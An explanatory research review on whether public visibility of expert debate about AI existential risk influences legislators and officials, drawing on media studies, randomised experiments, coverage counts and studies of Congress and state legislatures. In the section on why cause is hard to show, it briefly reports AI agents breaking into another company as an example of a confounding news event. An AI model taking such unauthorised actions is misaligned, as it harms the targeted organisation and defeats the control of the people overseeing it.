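# Public visibility of expert debate about AI risk and its influence on policymakers

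## What is being asked, and how influence can be recognised

Researchers who work on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how dangerous the technology is. Some believe that advanced systems could cause human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe, a possibility the field calls existential risk from AI. Others think this is very unlikely and want governments to deal first with harms people already suffer, such as fraud or discrimination by automated systems. The debate used to take place mostly in academic papers, online forums and private meetings. Since the mid-2010s, a growing share of it has appeared in newspapers, popular books, open letters, staged debates and published expert reports, where legislators and voters can follow it.

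Public visibility is the degree to which people outside the expert group can see that a debate is happening and what the participants say. Expert debate means open disagreement or joint deliberation among people with recognised knowledge of AI. It does not include a single warning or an agreed statement.

The question of whether visibility gives such a debate more influence over policy has three parts. The first is whether it raises attention, so that officials who ignored the subject begin to spend time on it. The second is whether it changes officials' positions. The third is whether it changes decisions, so that a government does something it would not otherwise have done. The answers can differ, since a minister may speak about AI every week without changing their opinion or signing anything.

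### Policy elites and the levels of uptake

Policy elites are legislators, ministers, senior officials, their staff, and the few outsiders they regularly consult. Uptake is what policy elites do with an expert claim. The table illustrates the five levels of uptake using the claim that companies should test a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) for dangerous abilities before releasing it.

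| Level of uptake | What policy elites do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Spend time on the claim | A committee holds a hearing on the testing of AI models |
| Stated position | Commit themselves in words | A minister says in a speech that testing should be compulsory |
| Formal proposal | Put a text into an official procedure | A senator introduces a bill that requires tests |
| Binding decision | Adopt a rule that others must obey | The bill becomes law |
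| Enforcement | Make the rule bite | A regulator fines a company that released an untested model |

A bill that passes a legislature but is vetoed, as California's SB 1047 was in 2024, counts only as a formal proposal. Stated positions also need careful reading, because politicians sometimes cite experts to justify a view they already held, or cite ongoing research as a reason not to act yet.

Scholars of how governments use research have long used a similar ladder with six stages: transmission, cognition, reference, effort, influence and application. Landry, in *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization*, found that the main barrier was at the first stage, getting research transmitted at all. That is a reason to expect visibility to matter, since publicity is one way to transmit a claim, but it gives much less reason to expect visibility to help at the later stages.

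Studies of the news media suggest that the higher levels are much harder to move. Walgrave and Van Aelst (2006), in *The Contingency of the Mass Media's Political Agenda Setting Power*, compared 19 studies of whether media coverage shifts politicians' priorities. Almost half reported a strong effect and four a considerable one, while three found a weak effect and four hardly any. Much of the disagreement came from differences in what the researchers measured. Those who found strong effects had all looked at symbolic agendas, such as the subjects a US president mentioned in speeches and press briefings. Those who looked at legislation or spending found much less influence. Most of the studies were American and none concerned AI, but the pattern gives good reason not to treat a hearing or a speech as equivalent to a law.

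Walgrave and Van Aelst sorted political reactions to media coverage into five types: no reaction, fast symbolic, slow symbolic, fast substantial and slow substantial. They expected quick reactions to be mostly symbolic, because a new policy needs votes, agreements and procedures. A law passed two years after an open letter may therefore mean much more than a statement made two days after it, but the law is harder to connect with the letter because many other things have happened in between.

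### Agenda-setting, framing and the policy window

Agenda-setting is the effect of media coverage on which issues people think about, rather than on what they conclude about them. If newspapers run stories about AI for a month, readers may come to rank it among the most important problems without becoming more or less afraid of it. Politicians respond differently from ordinary readers because a legislator who takes up an issue has to move time, staff and resources away from something else.

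Framing means presenting an issue so that one aspect of it defines the problem. Van Aelst (2014), in *Media, political agendas and public policy*, stresses that a frame often implies a remedy. He cites research which found that US press coverage of the death penalty shifted in the late 1990s towards the risk of executing innocent people, and that this contributed to a decline in death sentences. Two stories about AI can raise attention equally but push policy in opposite directions, because a story about safety points towards tests and limits, while one about competition with China points towards building faster.

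A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, an available proposal and political willingness coincide. The political scientist John Kingdon, who developed the idea, interviewed Washington insiders and concluded that the media mostly reported what the government was already doing, and that clear cases of independent media influence were fairly rare. On his account, publicity may help people notice a problem, but this does not change policy without a usable proposal and politicians willing to adopt it.

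### Four channels from debate to policy

Visibility can reach policy elites by several routes, and they leave different traces.

The shortest route is direct exposure, in which officials or their staff read or watch the debate themselves. Sevenans, in *One concept, many interpretations*, distinguishes what politicians can learn from a news story. Sometimes the story reveals something they did not know. More often it makes a known matter look urgent by giving it a lot of space, or it adds an interpretation. Sometimes they learn nothing because they have already heard everything from other contacts. A legislative aide who first learns from a newspaper that prominent researchers fear losing control of AI is an example of the first case. An adviser who has met those researchers for years would learn nothing new from the same story, but a week of front-page coverage may still change what the adviser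 can persuade a minister to do.

Expert debate can also influence elites indirectly, when they respond to how voters react to it. This can happen even if voters don't change their minds, because politicians often lack good data on public opinion and use the news as a substitute, and many believe that coverage sways the public whether or not it does. Researchers call this the influence of presumed influence. Van Aelst describes a study of members of the Israeli parliament in which this belief affected how hard they sought coverage and what they did in parliament. Polls that show no change in public opinion therefore don't rule out this indirect influence.

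Expert debate can also reach legislators through peers they respect. A legislator who never read an open letter may take the issue seriously because a colleague, party leader or trusted adviser raised it. Politicians also use the press to address one another. Van Aelst gives the example of Tony Blair, who went public before the Iraq War partly to influence members of parliament from his own party. Similarly, when a politician takes up an expert's argument in public, others can treat it as a signal of where their colleagues stand.

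Finally, visibility gives certain experts standing and access. Staff who need a witness for a hearing or a member for an advisory body tend to look for people whose names they know. An expert who became known through a televised debate may then persuade policymakers in private, months later and on a different point. This channel is the hardest for outsiders to detect because the public cannot read those private exchanges.

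Which information spreads through these routes also depends on what politicians want. Sevenans lists five motives for reacting to news: solving problems, representing the public, fighting other parties, gaining media coverage, and getting something through parliament while colleagues are interested in it. When politicians are fighting other parties, the better argument won't necessarily win, because a visible dispute gives every party an expert to quote.

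### Warning, consensus and dispute

Expert opinion can become visible in at least three forms. In a visible warning, one expert or a small group says there is a danger. In a visible consensus, many experts endorse the same statement. In a visible dispute, people with comparable credentials contradict each other in public.

A warning has the advantage of clarity. Walgrave and Van Aelst suggest that coverage may have more power over the political agenda when it defines a problem plainly and points to a solution than when it is full of qualifications. But officials can dismiss a lone expert as an eccentric. They can't dismiss a consensus this way, and Van Aelst notes that politicians find coverage harder to ignore the more consistent it is across outlets. However, many experts can agree on a statement only if it is short, so it may leave out what the government should do.

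Media coverage of disputes may draw policymakers' attention to an issue while delaying their decisions on it. Sevenans reports that news has a stronger effect on political agendas when it presents a conflict. Van Aelst describes research on US lawmaking in which more media attention sometimes slowed bills down, because coverage of opposing positions mobilised opponents and made compromise harder. A public quarrel among AI researchers might therefore put the subject on committees' agendas and also give them a reason to wait. The studies behind these findings dealt largely with political conflict, however, and legislators may treat a disagreement between scientists differently from one between parties. A public scientific disagreement might even increase trust, if seeing the objections answered persuades officials that nobody is hiding anything.

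Disputes also raise the problem of false balance, where coverage gives two sides equal weight although expert opinion is not evenly divided. It is hard to tell whether coverage of AI has this problem, because experts disagree about how opinion in their field is divided and about who counts as an expert.

### Muehlhauser's question of 2013

Some people who worried about AI were asking how elites would respond well before the subject attracted wide public attention. In May 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, published a post titled *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* He set out an argument for hope and credited its basic structure to the researcher Carl Shulman, but noted that Shulman did not necessarily endorse the details.

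The argument is that visible signals will probably precede human-level AI, that elites will probably take safety measures if such signals appear, and that the world will manage if they do. Muehlhauser supported the claim that elites would act by pointing out that governments had acted effectively on the risk from asteroids and were spending heavily on climate change. Elites would also have a selfish reason to prevent an AI disaster, since it would not spare them. To support the claim about signals, he noted that progress in fields such as speech recognition and computer vision had mostly been smooth. Leaders who lacked technical knowledge could still find good advisers by simple heuristics, such as looking for Nobel prizes.

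Muehlhauser did not find this very comforting. He wrote that elites often fail to act despite plenty of warning. He put the chance that AI would arrive without visible signals at more than 10 per cent and expected the safety measures to fall short. He also conceded that the argument, as he had stated it, was not deductively valid.

Most of the signals Muehlhauser had in mind were advances in the technology, which a politician can notice without following expert debate. The debate does affect the heuristic for choosing advisers, which is harder to apply when experts disagree in public. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, for example, shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, but have publicly taken opposite sides on whether AI threatens human survival, so a minister who selects experts by their prizes would get both answers.

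In mid-June Muehlhauser answered his own question with "probably not" in *Elites and AI*, a collection of opinions that he did not claim was representative. Jonah Sinick, a former researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell, was optimistic, partly because information about the dangers of AI was becoming more prominent. Paul Christiano expected the approach of human-level AI to become fairly clear in advance, perhaps years ahead, and governments to grow more concerned about safety as that happened. The economist James Miller doubted that understanding would be enough. In his example, the United States and China both know that haste could destroy the world, but both hurry anyway because neither is willing to let the other win. If Miller is right, a visible debate might not change decisions even if it succeeded completely in changing positions. The economist Robin Hanson replied that Miller's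 assumptions were extreme and unlikely, without explaining why.

MIRI then asked Sinick to examine how policymakers had handled earlier risks. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013), which concerns artificial general intelligence, presents the 2008 financial crisis as a modest reason for concern. Senior officials had ignored the regulator Brooksley Born when she warned about excessive leverage, and no existing agency was responsible for some of the risks. The response to ozone depletion looked more encouraging, because governments may have solved a global problem surprisingly quickly. Both cases are weak evidence as MIRI presents them, because Sinick based his impressions of the financial crisis on one book and had summarised only the first 100 pages of another on ozone. Born's case does show that a warning from inside government can reach the right people and still be ignored.

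### Why cause is hard to show

Suppose a group of experts publishes an open letter, newspapers cover it widely, and a legislature passes an AI law the following year. This sequence alone does not show that the publicity helped cause the law. Sevenans also requires that no outside factor produced both the coverage and the political action, that the politics did not produce the coverage, and that there is a plausible account of why the coverage would lead to the action.

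The outside factor is a confounding event, which happens at the same time as the publicity and could itself explain the response. A new AI model may frighten journalists and legislators in the same week, and each group may then act independently. For example, an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned in September 2026 after news that OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face, so either the news or the resignation could have caused a reaction in Congress. Researchers can control for accidents and official statistics, but Sevenans points out that it is harder to control for the constant messages that interest groups and citizens send to both journalists and politicians.

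Politicians also create coverage. A senator who has already decided to introduce a bill may first invite well-known experts to a hearing, which the press reports. The coverage then comes before the bill, even though the senator's plan for the bill led to the coverage. Journalists seldom reveal who prompted a story, so an outside observer can rarely correct for this.

Organisers also time their publicity. A campaign group with a letter to publish will hold it until a committee is about to meet or a summit is near, which is when new policy is most likely anyway. A group with no influence could therefore build up an impressive record of publicity followed by new policy.

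Publicity may still play a smaller role in such cases. Sevenans imagines a member of parliament who introduces a bill on healthcare fraud after a newspaper exposes it. If the member learned of the fraud from the newspaper and acts because voters are upset, the coverage was crucial. If the member had known for years and was already looking for a solution, the coverage only sped up the work. A list of dates would look the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing what the politician knew beforehand, whether a draft existed before the publicity, and whether the text changed afterwards.

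Experiments avoid the problem of timing because researchers decide at random who sees which message, but they mostly measure what participants think or say soon afterwards. Researchers cannot randomly choose which legislatures are exposed to public debate about AI, so evidence about binding decisions and enforcement has to come largely from case histories.

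## What press coverage does to experts, the public and politicians

A few studies come close to isolating the effect of press coverage, because an accident or a random draw determined what readers saw. None is about AI, and they measure effects on different audiences: scientists, people who post on social media, and readers of a news website.

### The newspaper strike of 1978

David Phillips, a sociologist at the University of California, San Diego, and his colleagues studied whether scientists pay more attention to research after a newspaper reports it. In a paper published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991, they counted how often other researchers cited articles from that journal (UCSD, 1991).

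The researchers first compared articles from 1979 that the *New York Times* had reported on with articles of the same category, in the same issue of the journal, that the newspaper had not covered. The covered articles received 73 per cent more citations in the first year after publication, and they stayed significantly ahead in each of the ten years studied.

Coverage may have caused this difference by bringing the articles to the attention of other scientists. Or the newspaper's reporters may have been good at picking important research, which would have collected more citations even without the coverage. In an ordinary year, both explanations predict the same result.

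A strike allowed Phillips to separate the effect of publicity from that of article quality. From August to November 1978 the *Times* produced a reduced edition for the record but sold no copies to the public. Its staff still selected medical articles, but readers did not see the selections. If the newspaper was only picking better articles, those it selected during the strike should also have received more citations than those it ignored. Phillips found no such advantage and concluded that the publicity itself had made the difference in 1979.

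The comparison is unusually clean because the strike had nothing to do with medical research, but it covers only three months, one journal and one newspaper. The staff may also have chosen stories differently for a shorter edition that nobody would buy. The effect in 1979 may not have come from the *Times* alone because, as Phillips noted, many other media followed its lead. *How open science helps researchers succeed* describes the study as small and treats the evidence for a citation advantage as tentative, although it also cites a 2003 study that found a correlation in the same direction.

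The test is hard to repeat without another strike. *How do the media report cancer research* looked for a similar effect from BBC coverage by comparing the number of citations each paper received with the typical number for its journal. This adjusts for the journal's standing, but the BBC may still pick the best papers within each journal.

Phillips suggested that scientists who face more research than they can read use the newspaper as a filter. Those who read both publications see a finding twice, and others look up an article only because they saw it in the *Times*. *Research on Reporting*, from the National Association of Science Writers, goes further, concluding that scientists seem to assume that prominently covered research is more important, even within their own specialties.

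If AI researchers behave the same way, publicity could change which of them have influence before any politician is involved. A newspaper story about a paper on losing control of AI might lead other specialists to read and cite the paper, making its author better known among the people a minister asks for advice. Citations are an imperfect sign of influence, however, because researchers also cite work they think is wrong. Phillips planned to investigate whether press coverage leads scientists to give some articles too much weight.

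### An experiment with randomly timed news

King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, studied the wider public. They persuaded 48 mostly small news outlets, 33 of which took part in the main experiments, to publish certain articles at randomly chosen times. The negotiations and experiments took nearly five years.

Each experiment began with one of 11 policy areas, such as immigration, climate or education. Between two and five outlets volunteered to write about it and agreed on a narrower subject, much as outlets do when they collaborate on an investigation. The researchers then chose two consecutive weeks in which they expected the rest of the news to be similar. They randomly picked one week for the outlets to publish, usually on the Tuesday, and the outlets carried on as usual in the other. The researchers then compared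 the number of Twitter posts about the policy area in the two weeks.

Because the week of publication was drawn at random, a surge of interest from some other cause was as likely to fall in the week without the articles as in the week with them. Such surges should roughly cancel out across 35 pairs of weeks, and the remaining difference is the effect of publishing.

That effect was large for about three extra articles per experiment. Posts about the whole policy area rose by 19.4 per cent on the first day, and the articles led to about 13,166 additional posts over the week. King and colleagues report this as a 62.7 per cent increase, which compares the week's extra posts with the volume of a single average day. Measured against the whole week's volume, the increase was 10.4 per cent. The effect had faded to about zero by the sixth day.

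Part of the increase came from more people joining the discussion. On the first day, the number of different authors rose by 23.9 per cent, or about 3,287 people. The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans, men and women, and different regions of the country. The balance of opinion in the posts also moved 2.3 percentage points toward the views in the articles. The articles may have changed some people's minds, or they may only have prompted people who already agreed with them to speak up.

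A front-page story in a national newspaper may have a much larger effect than the articles in the experiment. King and colleagues looked informally at a surprise *New York Times* story about fracking and drinking water, and saw discussion of water issues rise by more than 300 per cent for a day. The story's timing was not randomised, so this result is only suggestive. The experiment excluded breaking news, because its articles had to stay topical whichever week was randomly chosen, and it ran mostly in quiet weeks. An open letter about AI published in a busy news week might have less effect, or it might have more because other outlets are already interested.

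The experiment measured what people posted but did not track whether the posts reached or influenced legislators. King and colleagues argue that governments respond to collective public expression, which is plausible, but a rise in posts that fades within a week would have to recur many times to keep a subject before a legislature for months. The experiment does show that a handful of small outlets can start a national discussion, at least for a few days.

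### Knowledge without changed opinions

The idea of agenda-setting goes back to a 1972 paper by Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) reviews later work on it. By 2008, some scholars doubted that traditional media could still set a national agenda, because people could choose outlets that matched their existing interests. A later Swedish study found that traditional news media still could. Issues they covered more tended to become more important to the public over time, while issues with little coverage showed no such effect.

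*Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments on how news affects readers' knowledge and opinions. The researchers ran them with Focus Online, a large German news website, between December 2022 and October 2023. The experiments covered crime, the economy, the environment and gender equality, and more than 15,000 readers took part. Volunteers browsed a realistic copy of the site's home page that the researchers controlled. Some saw a true report, for example that crime had fallen for the fifth year in a row, and others saw a false version in which crime had risen. The story appeared either as regular news or as sponsored content from an unknown website. The researchers then asked participants about the facts, their related attitudes and a related policy, and afterwards told them which reports were false.

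The news strongly affected readers' factual beliefs. In the crime experiment, 68.5 per cent of those who saw the true news report answered correctly that crime had fallen, compared with 35.2 per cent of those who saw the false one. Even the sponsored version produced a difference of 23.7 percentage points. But the effects on attitudes and policy preferences were close to zero in all four experiments.

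These null results cannot show what months of coverage would do, because readers saw one short item and answered the questions immediately afterwards. Some of the policy questions were also only loosely connected with the news. For example, readers who learned that crime had fallen were asked whether the police should be allowed to use facial recognition in public places, and they could reasonably give the same answer with or without that news. Still, the results suggest that a news report could teach people that prominent researchers fear human extinction from AI without making them more likely to support a particular law.

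### When politicians respond

Findings about the public do not directly apply to legislators, who have other sources of information and more to lose from acting. Walgrave and Van Aelst's review found that the media had stronger effects on speeches than on laws. They also argued that the media's influence depends particularly on the issue, the outlet and the politician's position.

Press coverage can change priorities more when it concerns a danger people cannot observe themselves than when it concerns something they notice without a newspaper, such as rising prices. Existential risk from AI is a danger of the first kind, while job losses from AI could become something people notice for themselves if enough voters experience them. Outlets that politicians and other journalists read closely are likely to have more effect than those with only a large audience. The effect also depends on a politician's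 position, because an opposition party can use bad news to attack the government, whereas a minister has to answer for it and may want the subject to go away.

Whether politicians follow public opinion or lead it also depends on a country's institutions. Bruinsma and colleagues cite US research in which legislators responded closely to public opinion, but note that in European countries, where parties are more disciplined, parties have often led their voters. When computers and robots became a political issue in Sweden in the 1980s and 1990s, voters followed the views of party representatives rather than the reverse. In such a system, a newspaper campaign that changes public opinion may accomplish little unless it also persuades party leaders. In Britain, however, researchers have found that the national press tends to lead public debate, although politicians and editors influence each other.

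### What newspapers write about AI

How much the AI risk debate can benefit from press coverage also depends on how much of that coverage is about the debate. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language articles about AI that news outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model, GPT-4o, to find the 16,312 articles that mentioned negative effects of AI and to sort those effects into categories. The table gives the share of these articles that mentioned each of six types of risk. An article could mention several.

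| Type of risk | Share of articles | Typical subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Job losses, deception, election misinformation |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Privacy, discrimination, copyright |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Over-reliance on AI, harm to mental health |
| Content safety | 8.3% | Sexual abuse material, violent content |
| Existential | 7.2% | Human extinction, loss of control over AI |
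| Environmental | 1.9% | Energy and water use |

The 7.2 per cent is a share only of the articles that mentioned some harm. It amounts to about 1,180 articles, or less than 3 per cent of the nearly 43,000 AI articles the researchers could download. Existential risk was thus a small part of AI news, even in a period that included the release of ChatGPT and the open letters of 2023. European and Middle Eastern outlets gave it the most attention, at about 9 per cent, and African outlets the least.

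These figures are rough. The model put about 15 per cent of 1,060 descriptions of harm that the researchers had sorted by hand into a clearly wrong category. The researchers dropped the categories in which it performed worst. They could not download most of the articles they had found, often because of paywalls. Policy elites may well read subscription newspapers more than most people do, so the sample may underrepresent the coverage that reaches them.

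*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, a second study by the same researchers, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, examined national and political differences more closely. It used 12,385 articles from the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, and a different set of risk categories, which the model applied much more accurately. Socioeconomic and environmental harms appeared in 44.6 per cent of the South African articles and 25.1 per cent of the Israeli ones. Misuse by malicious actors ranged from 31.1 per cent of articles in the United States to 38.6 per cent in Australia. AI safety failures and limitations appeared in about a fifth of US articles, but that category includes ordinary unreliability as well as extinction scenarios, so the figure does not measure how much of the coverage dealt with catastrophe.

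Left-leaning and right-leaning US outlets differed in how often they covered misuse of AI and in what they meant by it. Misuse appeared in 43.1 per cent of articles from right-leaning outlets and 36.2 per cent of those from left-leaning ones. Right-leaning outlets' fears included governments making AI "woke" or removing conservative views from the internet, while left-leaning outlets' fears included the spread of extremist content and false claims of voter fraud. In articles about safety failures, left-leaning outlets described unreliable chatbots, while right-leaning ones more often described a loss of control or the end of humanity. Only about 460 of the US articles came from right-leaning outlets, so the percentages for those outlets are less certain.

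A Republican and a Democratic staffer could both read a great deal about the dangers of AI and form different ideas of what the problem is.

### Academics on the opinion pages in Sweden

To find out who leads the public argument, Bruinsma and colleagues searched the opinion sections of Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 articles that were really about AI. Academics wrote 31 of these, people in industry 15, politicians 14 and non-governmental organisations 10. People from industry and academia wrote the remaining four together. The number of articles rose sharply from January 2023, shortly after the release of ChatGPT.

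The researchers also recorded whether each article's main argument concerned a long-term (hypothetical or existential) risk, a short-term risk, or no risk at all. Eleven articles were about long-term risks and 31 about short-term ones. No politician or computer scientist had written about long-term risk, and most of the politicians' articles did not argue about risk at all. The articles on long-term risk came mostly from mathematicians, economists and philosophers, and a single author wrote all four by mathematicians.

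A few energetic people can therefore make up much of a visible debate in a small country, so counting opinion articles gives a poor estimate of how experts are divided. False balance can arise in the same way, without any editor intending it. The study is small, and the counts in its table of authors and risks do not add up exactly. One of its authors had co-written two of the articles, although other members of the team classified those. The study still supports the claim that academics were more prominent than politicians in this debate, but it did not examine whether any politician changed position as a result.

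### Do newspapers follow official disputes?

The political scientist W. Lance Bennett proposed in 1990 that journalists "index" the range of views they report to the range they find among officials. Newspapers give space to critics of a war when leading politicians disagree about it, but the critics largely disappear from the news when the politicians agree, however many there are outside government. If this indexing hypothesis holds for AI, experts who disagree will receive sustained coverage mainly after officials have begun to disagree, and the coverage would be a result of political interest rather than its cause.

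The Swedish articles are hard to reconcile with a strict version of the indexing hypothesis. Eleven of them argued about long-term risk while none of the politicians' articles did, so the politicians writing in the same pages had not set the limits of the debate. But opinion pages invite outsiders to contribute, so indexing should be weakest there, and news reports would be a harder test. The debate also showed some official influence, since ten of the 74 articles were about regulation, including the European Union's proposed AI law.

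Phillips's study shows that a newspaper can draw attention to work it found in a scientific journal, without a dispute among officials to prompt the coverage. But medical discoveries are very different from the political disputes Bennett had in mind, and the people who responded to the coverage were researchers.

The experiment by King and colleagues is more directly about politics. The random draw decided when the articles appeared, so officials could not have caused the difference between the two weeks. This rules out the idea that coverage only reflects discussion already under way. But it does not show that newspapers usually act without a cue from officials, because the researchers deliberately removed the normal reasons for choosing a date. All 11 policy areas were also already major national issues, and many, such as abortion and immigration, had divided American politicians for decades.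 An unfamiliar risk on which no party had a position might not have produced the same response.

Coverage of AI shows signs of both patterns. Bruinsma and colleagues describe a study of English-language news in which coverage of generative AI peaked around major technical advances and around policy debates. The peaks around policy debates are what Bennett would expect, while those around technical advances do not depend on officials. The partisan language in US outlets also fits indexing, because complaints about "woke" AI resemble arguments politicians were already having about social media. But neither of the studies by Allaham and colleagues compared the dates of articles with the dates of official statements, so they cannot show whether the press or officials spoke first.

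Indexing could explain why some coverage lasts but not how it began. An expert warning may reach the front page because it is surprising, then disappear within days unless politicians start to argue about it. To tell whether the press led or followed politicians in a particular AI episode, one would need to know whether newspapers quoted the experts before any senior politician raised the subject, and whether they kept quoting them when politicians showed no interest.

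## Studies of legislators and officials facing AI policy

Researchers have also studied policymakers directly, by emailing legislators, tracking what members of Congress post and surveying local officials. Most of their work on AI dates from before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so it describes officials who were largely new to the subject. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff count nearly 150 AI-related bills in US state legislatures from 2019 to 2022. ACLU and CNTR (2026), a civil liberties organisation and a research centre at Brown University, analysed 1,804 state and federal bills. The two counts cover different things, but legislators today have clearly seen far more proposals about AI than the legislators in the early studies had.

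### Emails to state legislators in 2021

In late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT's release, two political scientists worked with an AI think tank to test which kinds of message would get state legislators to look at AI policy (Schiff and Schiff, 2023, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*). They emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices, and each office received one of six versions, chosen at random.

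Each email combined one of three types of content with one of two frames, technological competition or the ethical implications of AI. Some emails told a story, such as that of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Others gave neutral facts about AI and linked to a fact sheet. The control emails only described the think tank and linked to its website. The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked through to the story or fact sheet, or registered for or attended a webinar for legislators that December.

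Emails with expert information raised legislators' engagement by 28 per cent over the control emails, and emails with narratives raised it by 34 per cent. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. In their summary for a London School of Economics blog, they give the figure for narratives as 30 per cent. The ethical frame worked as well as the competitive one for legislators of both parties.

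These are relative increases, so their practical size depends on how many offices respond to an ordinary email. If 20 in every 1,000 offices responded to the control version, a 34 per cent increase would mean about seven more. If 200 did, it would mean 68 more. The starting rate was probably low. When the same researchers emailed a survey invitation to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, 129 offices (about 2 per cent) took part. A survey takes more effort than a click, but this gives some idea of how often legislators respond to researchers they don't know.

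State legislatures range from those with full-time legislators and many staff to those that meet for only a month a year. Offices in better-resourced legislatures engaged more with the emails, which worried Schiff and Schiff because the legislatures with the least access to information probably need it most. Offices in states that had not yet passed laws on AI also engaged more, which suggests that outside information attracts more interest when a subject is new. The same emails might therefore have less effect today.

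A click shows only attention, the lowest level of uptake. Someone in the office wanted to see more, but that person may have been an aide who never mentioned it to the legislator. A click doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, and the study did not track whether the offices later introduced or supported bills. The three groups also received different links, and a story about a wrongful arrest may be more interesting to click on than an organisation's home page.

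The experiment also used private messages, with no publicity and no disagreement between experts. It can show that an expert doesn't need a famous name or a newspaper story to get some legislators' attention, but not whether those offices would have responded more if they had already seen the subject in the news.

Stories do not always help. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes a series of trials in which researchers emailed legislators about addiction. In the first two trials, legislators clicked on a fact sheet more often when the sender described their own experience with substance use or their reasons for studying it. When later emails told someone else's story, legislators opened, answered and clicked on them less often. The AI emails that told other people's stories, such as Williams's arrest, still did well, perhaps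 because legislators were less familiar with AI and found an example more useful. But if the addiction results also apply to AI, a researcher who explains why they became worried about AI could get a better response than a campaign group that repeats the researcher's story.

### What Congress, the public and the press wrote about AI

Schiff (2024), *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, is the study that comes closest to testing whether the press leads or follows politicians on AI. It covers January 2017 to December 2019. Schiff collected about 4.9 million public posts on Twitter with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI from members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles that mentioned artificial intelligence. He used keyword lists to identify three frames: innovation and the economy, ethics, and competition between countries. A message could contain more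 than one frame.

Schiff first compared the groups in pairs to see whether one group wrote more about AI in weeks when the other did. The table shows how much one group's weekly output rose when the other's was one standard deviation higher, roughly a normal week-to-week swing. Asterisks mark results that were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Relationship | All AI messages | Innovation | Ethics | Competition |
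|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public to Congress | 22.4%* | 20.2%* | 13.1% | 3.7% |
| *New York Times* to Congress | 13.1%* | 18.0%* | 13.6% | 3.7% |
| Congress to public | 2.4%* | 1.7%* | 2.8% | 1.4% |
| Congress to *New York Times* | 8.5%* | 9.0%* | 6.1% | 1.2% |

The largest figure, 22.4 per cent, amounts to about one and a half extra tweets a week from the whole of Congress.

Because these comparisons look at a single week, they can't show who moved first. Schiff therefore also used vector autoregression, a method that predicts each group's output from what all the groups wrote in earlier weeks. In simplified form, his equation for Congress is:

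C(t) = a + b₁C(t−1) + b₂C(t−2) + p₁P(t−1) + p₂P(t−2) + n₁N(t−1) + n₂N(t−2) + error

C, P and N are the numbers of AI messages from Congress, the public and the newspaper, and t is the week. The public and the newspaper each have a similar equation. The equation includes Congress's own earlier tweets because a busy week often follows another busy week, whatever anyone else is doing. If adding the public's terms, p₁ and p₂, to these still improves the prediction, public attention tends to come before congressional attention.

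Schiff found that public attention explained about 9 to 10 per cent of the variation in Congress's attention to AI, while Congress had no such effect on the public. The pattern appeared for AI messages overall and for those about innovation, but not for those about ethics or competition. The newspaper's effect on Congress was smaller and borderline, since the range of plausible values included zero.

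The findings on the press don't show whether journalists or politicians take up AI first. Congress and the *New York Times* wrote more about AI in the same weeks, and the method that separates the weeks gave a weaker result, which is little evidence that the newspaper usually went first. They may have influenced each other within days, or both may have reacted to the same events. Articles in the *Times* had no detectable effect on the number of public #AI posts. King and colleagues found such an effect on public discussion in their randomised experiment, but people who use the hashtag probably follow AI closely and may hear the news before the newspaper reports it.

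The word "public" needs care here because Schiff counted anyone who used the hashtag, which could include companies advertising software, AI researchers and ordinary voters. He suggests that the unusual mix of people who discuss AI on social media explains why they wrote so much about innovation. He also cites a study of 100 policy topics which found that the general public did not lead the priorities of Congress. The exception he found for AI may reflect the influence of a small, interested group rather than public opinion.

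One group moving first also doesn't prove that it caused the other to move. If news of an outside event, such as a product launch, reached users of the hashtag a week before it reached Congress, the method would count the delay as public influence. Schiff acknowledges that he left out such events and warns that his results can't safely support a causal conclusion.

The study found no clear effect on ethics, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. In the single-week comparisons, the estimates for ethics were 13 to 14 per cent for both the public and the press, similar to the press's overall effect on Congress but less certain, and Congress had sent only 413 tweets about ethics in three years. The estimates for competition with other countries were close to zero. Schiff suggests that policymakers may rely on military and geopolitical specialists on that subject.

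Congress became much more interested in ethics during those years. The share of its AI tweets that used the ethics frame rose from almost nothing to about half, while among the public it rose only from 5 or 6 per cent to 8 per cent. Something other than the volume of #AI posts must have produced most of that change. In his doctoral dissertation, *Setting the Agenda for AI*, Schiff (2022) concluded that the US agenda on AI "remains primarily expert-driven". This is a judgement about the whole period, based on policy documents, social media and the email experiment, rather than a measurement of what experts caused. If he is right, experts influenced AI policy in Washington before most voters paid attention to their arguments. He also found that the concern with ethics was partly superficial, and that policymakers still mostly thought about AI in terms of economic innovation and competition.

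Schiff's ethics category grouped safety with many other subjects, such as bias and human rights, and he notes that a separate "AI safety" frame became popular only later. His data are therefore very weak evidence of how Congress would respond to a public argument over human extinction.

### Giving officials evidence directly

Experts can try to influence policymakers privately by presenting evidence to them in person. The best test of whether this changes decisions is a study of tax collection in Brazil. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) took 1,818 mayors who were due to attend a convention in 2016 and randomly invited 881 of them to a 45-minute session about research on reminder letters to taxpayers. Several randomised trials elsewhere had shown that such letters make people more likely to pay. The mayors received a printed summary at the end of the session.

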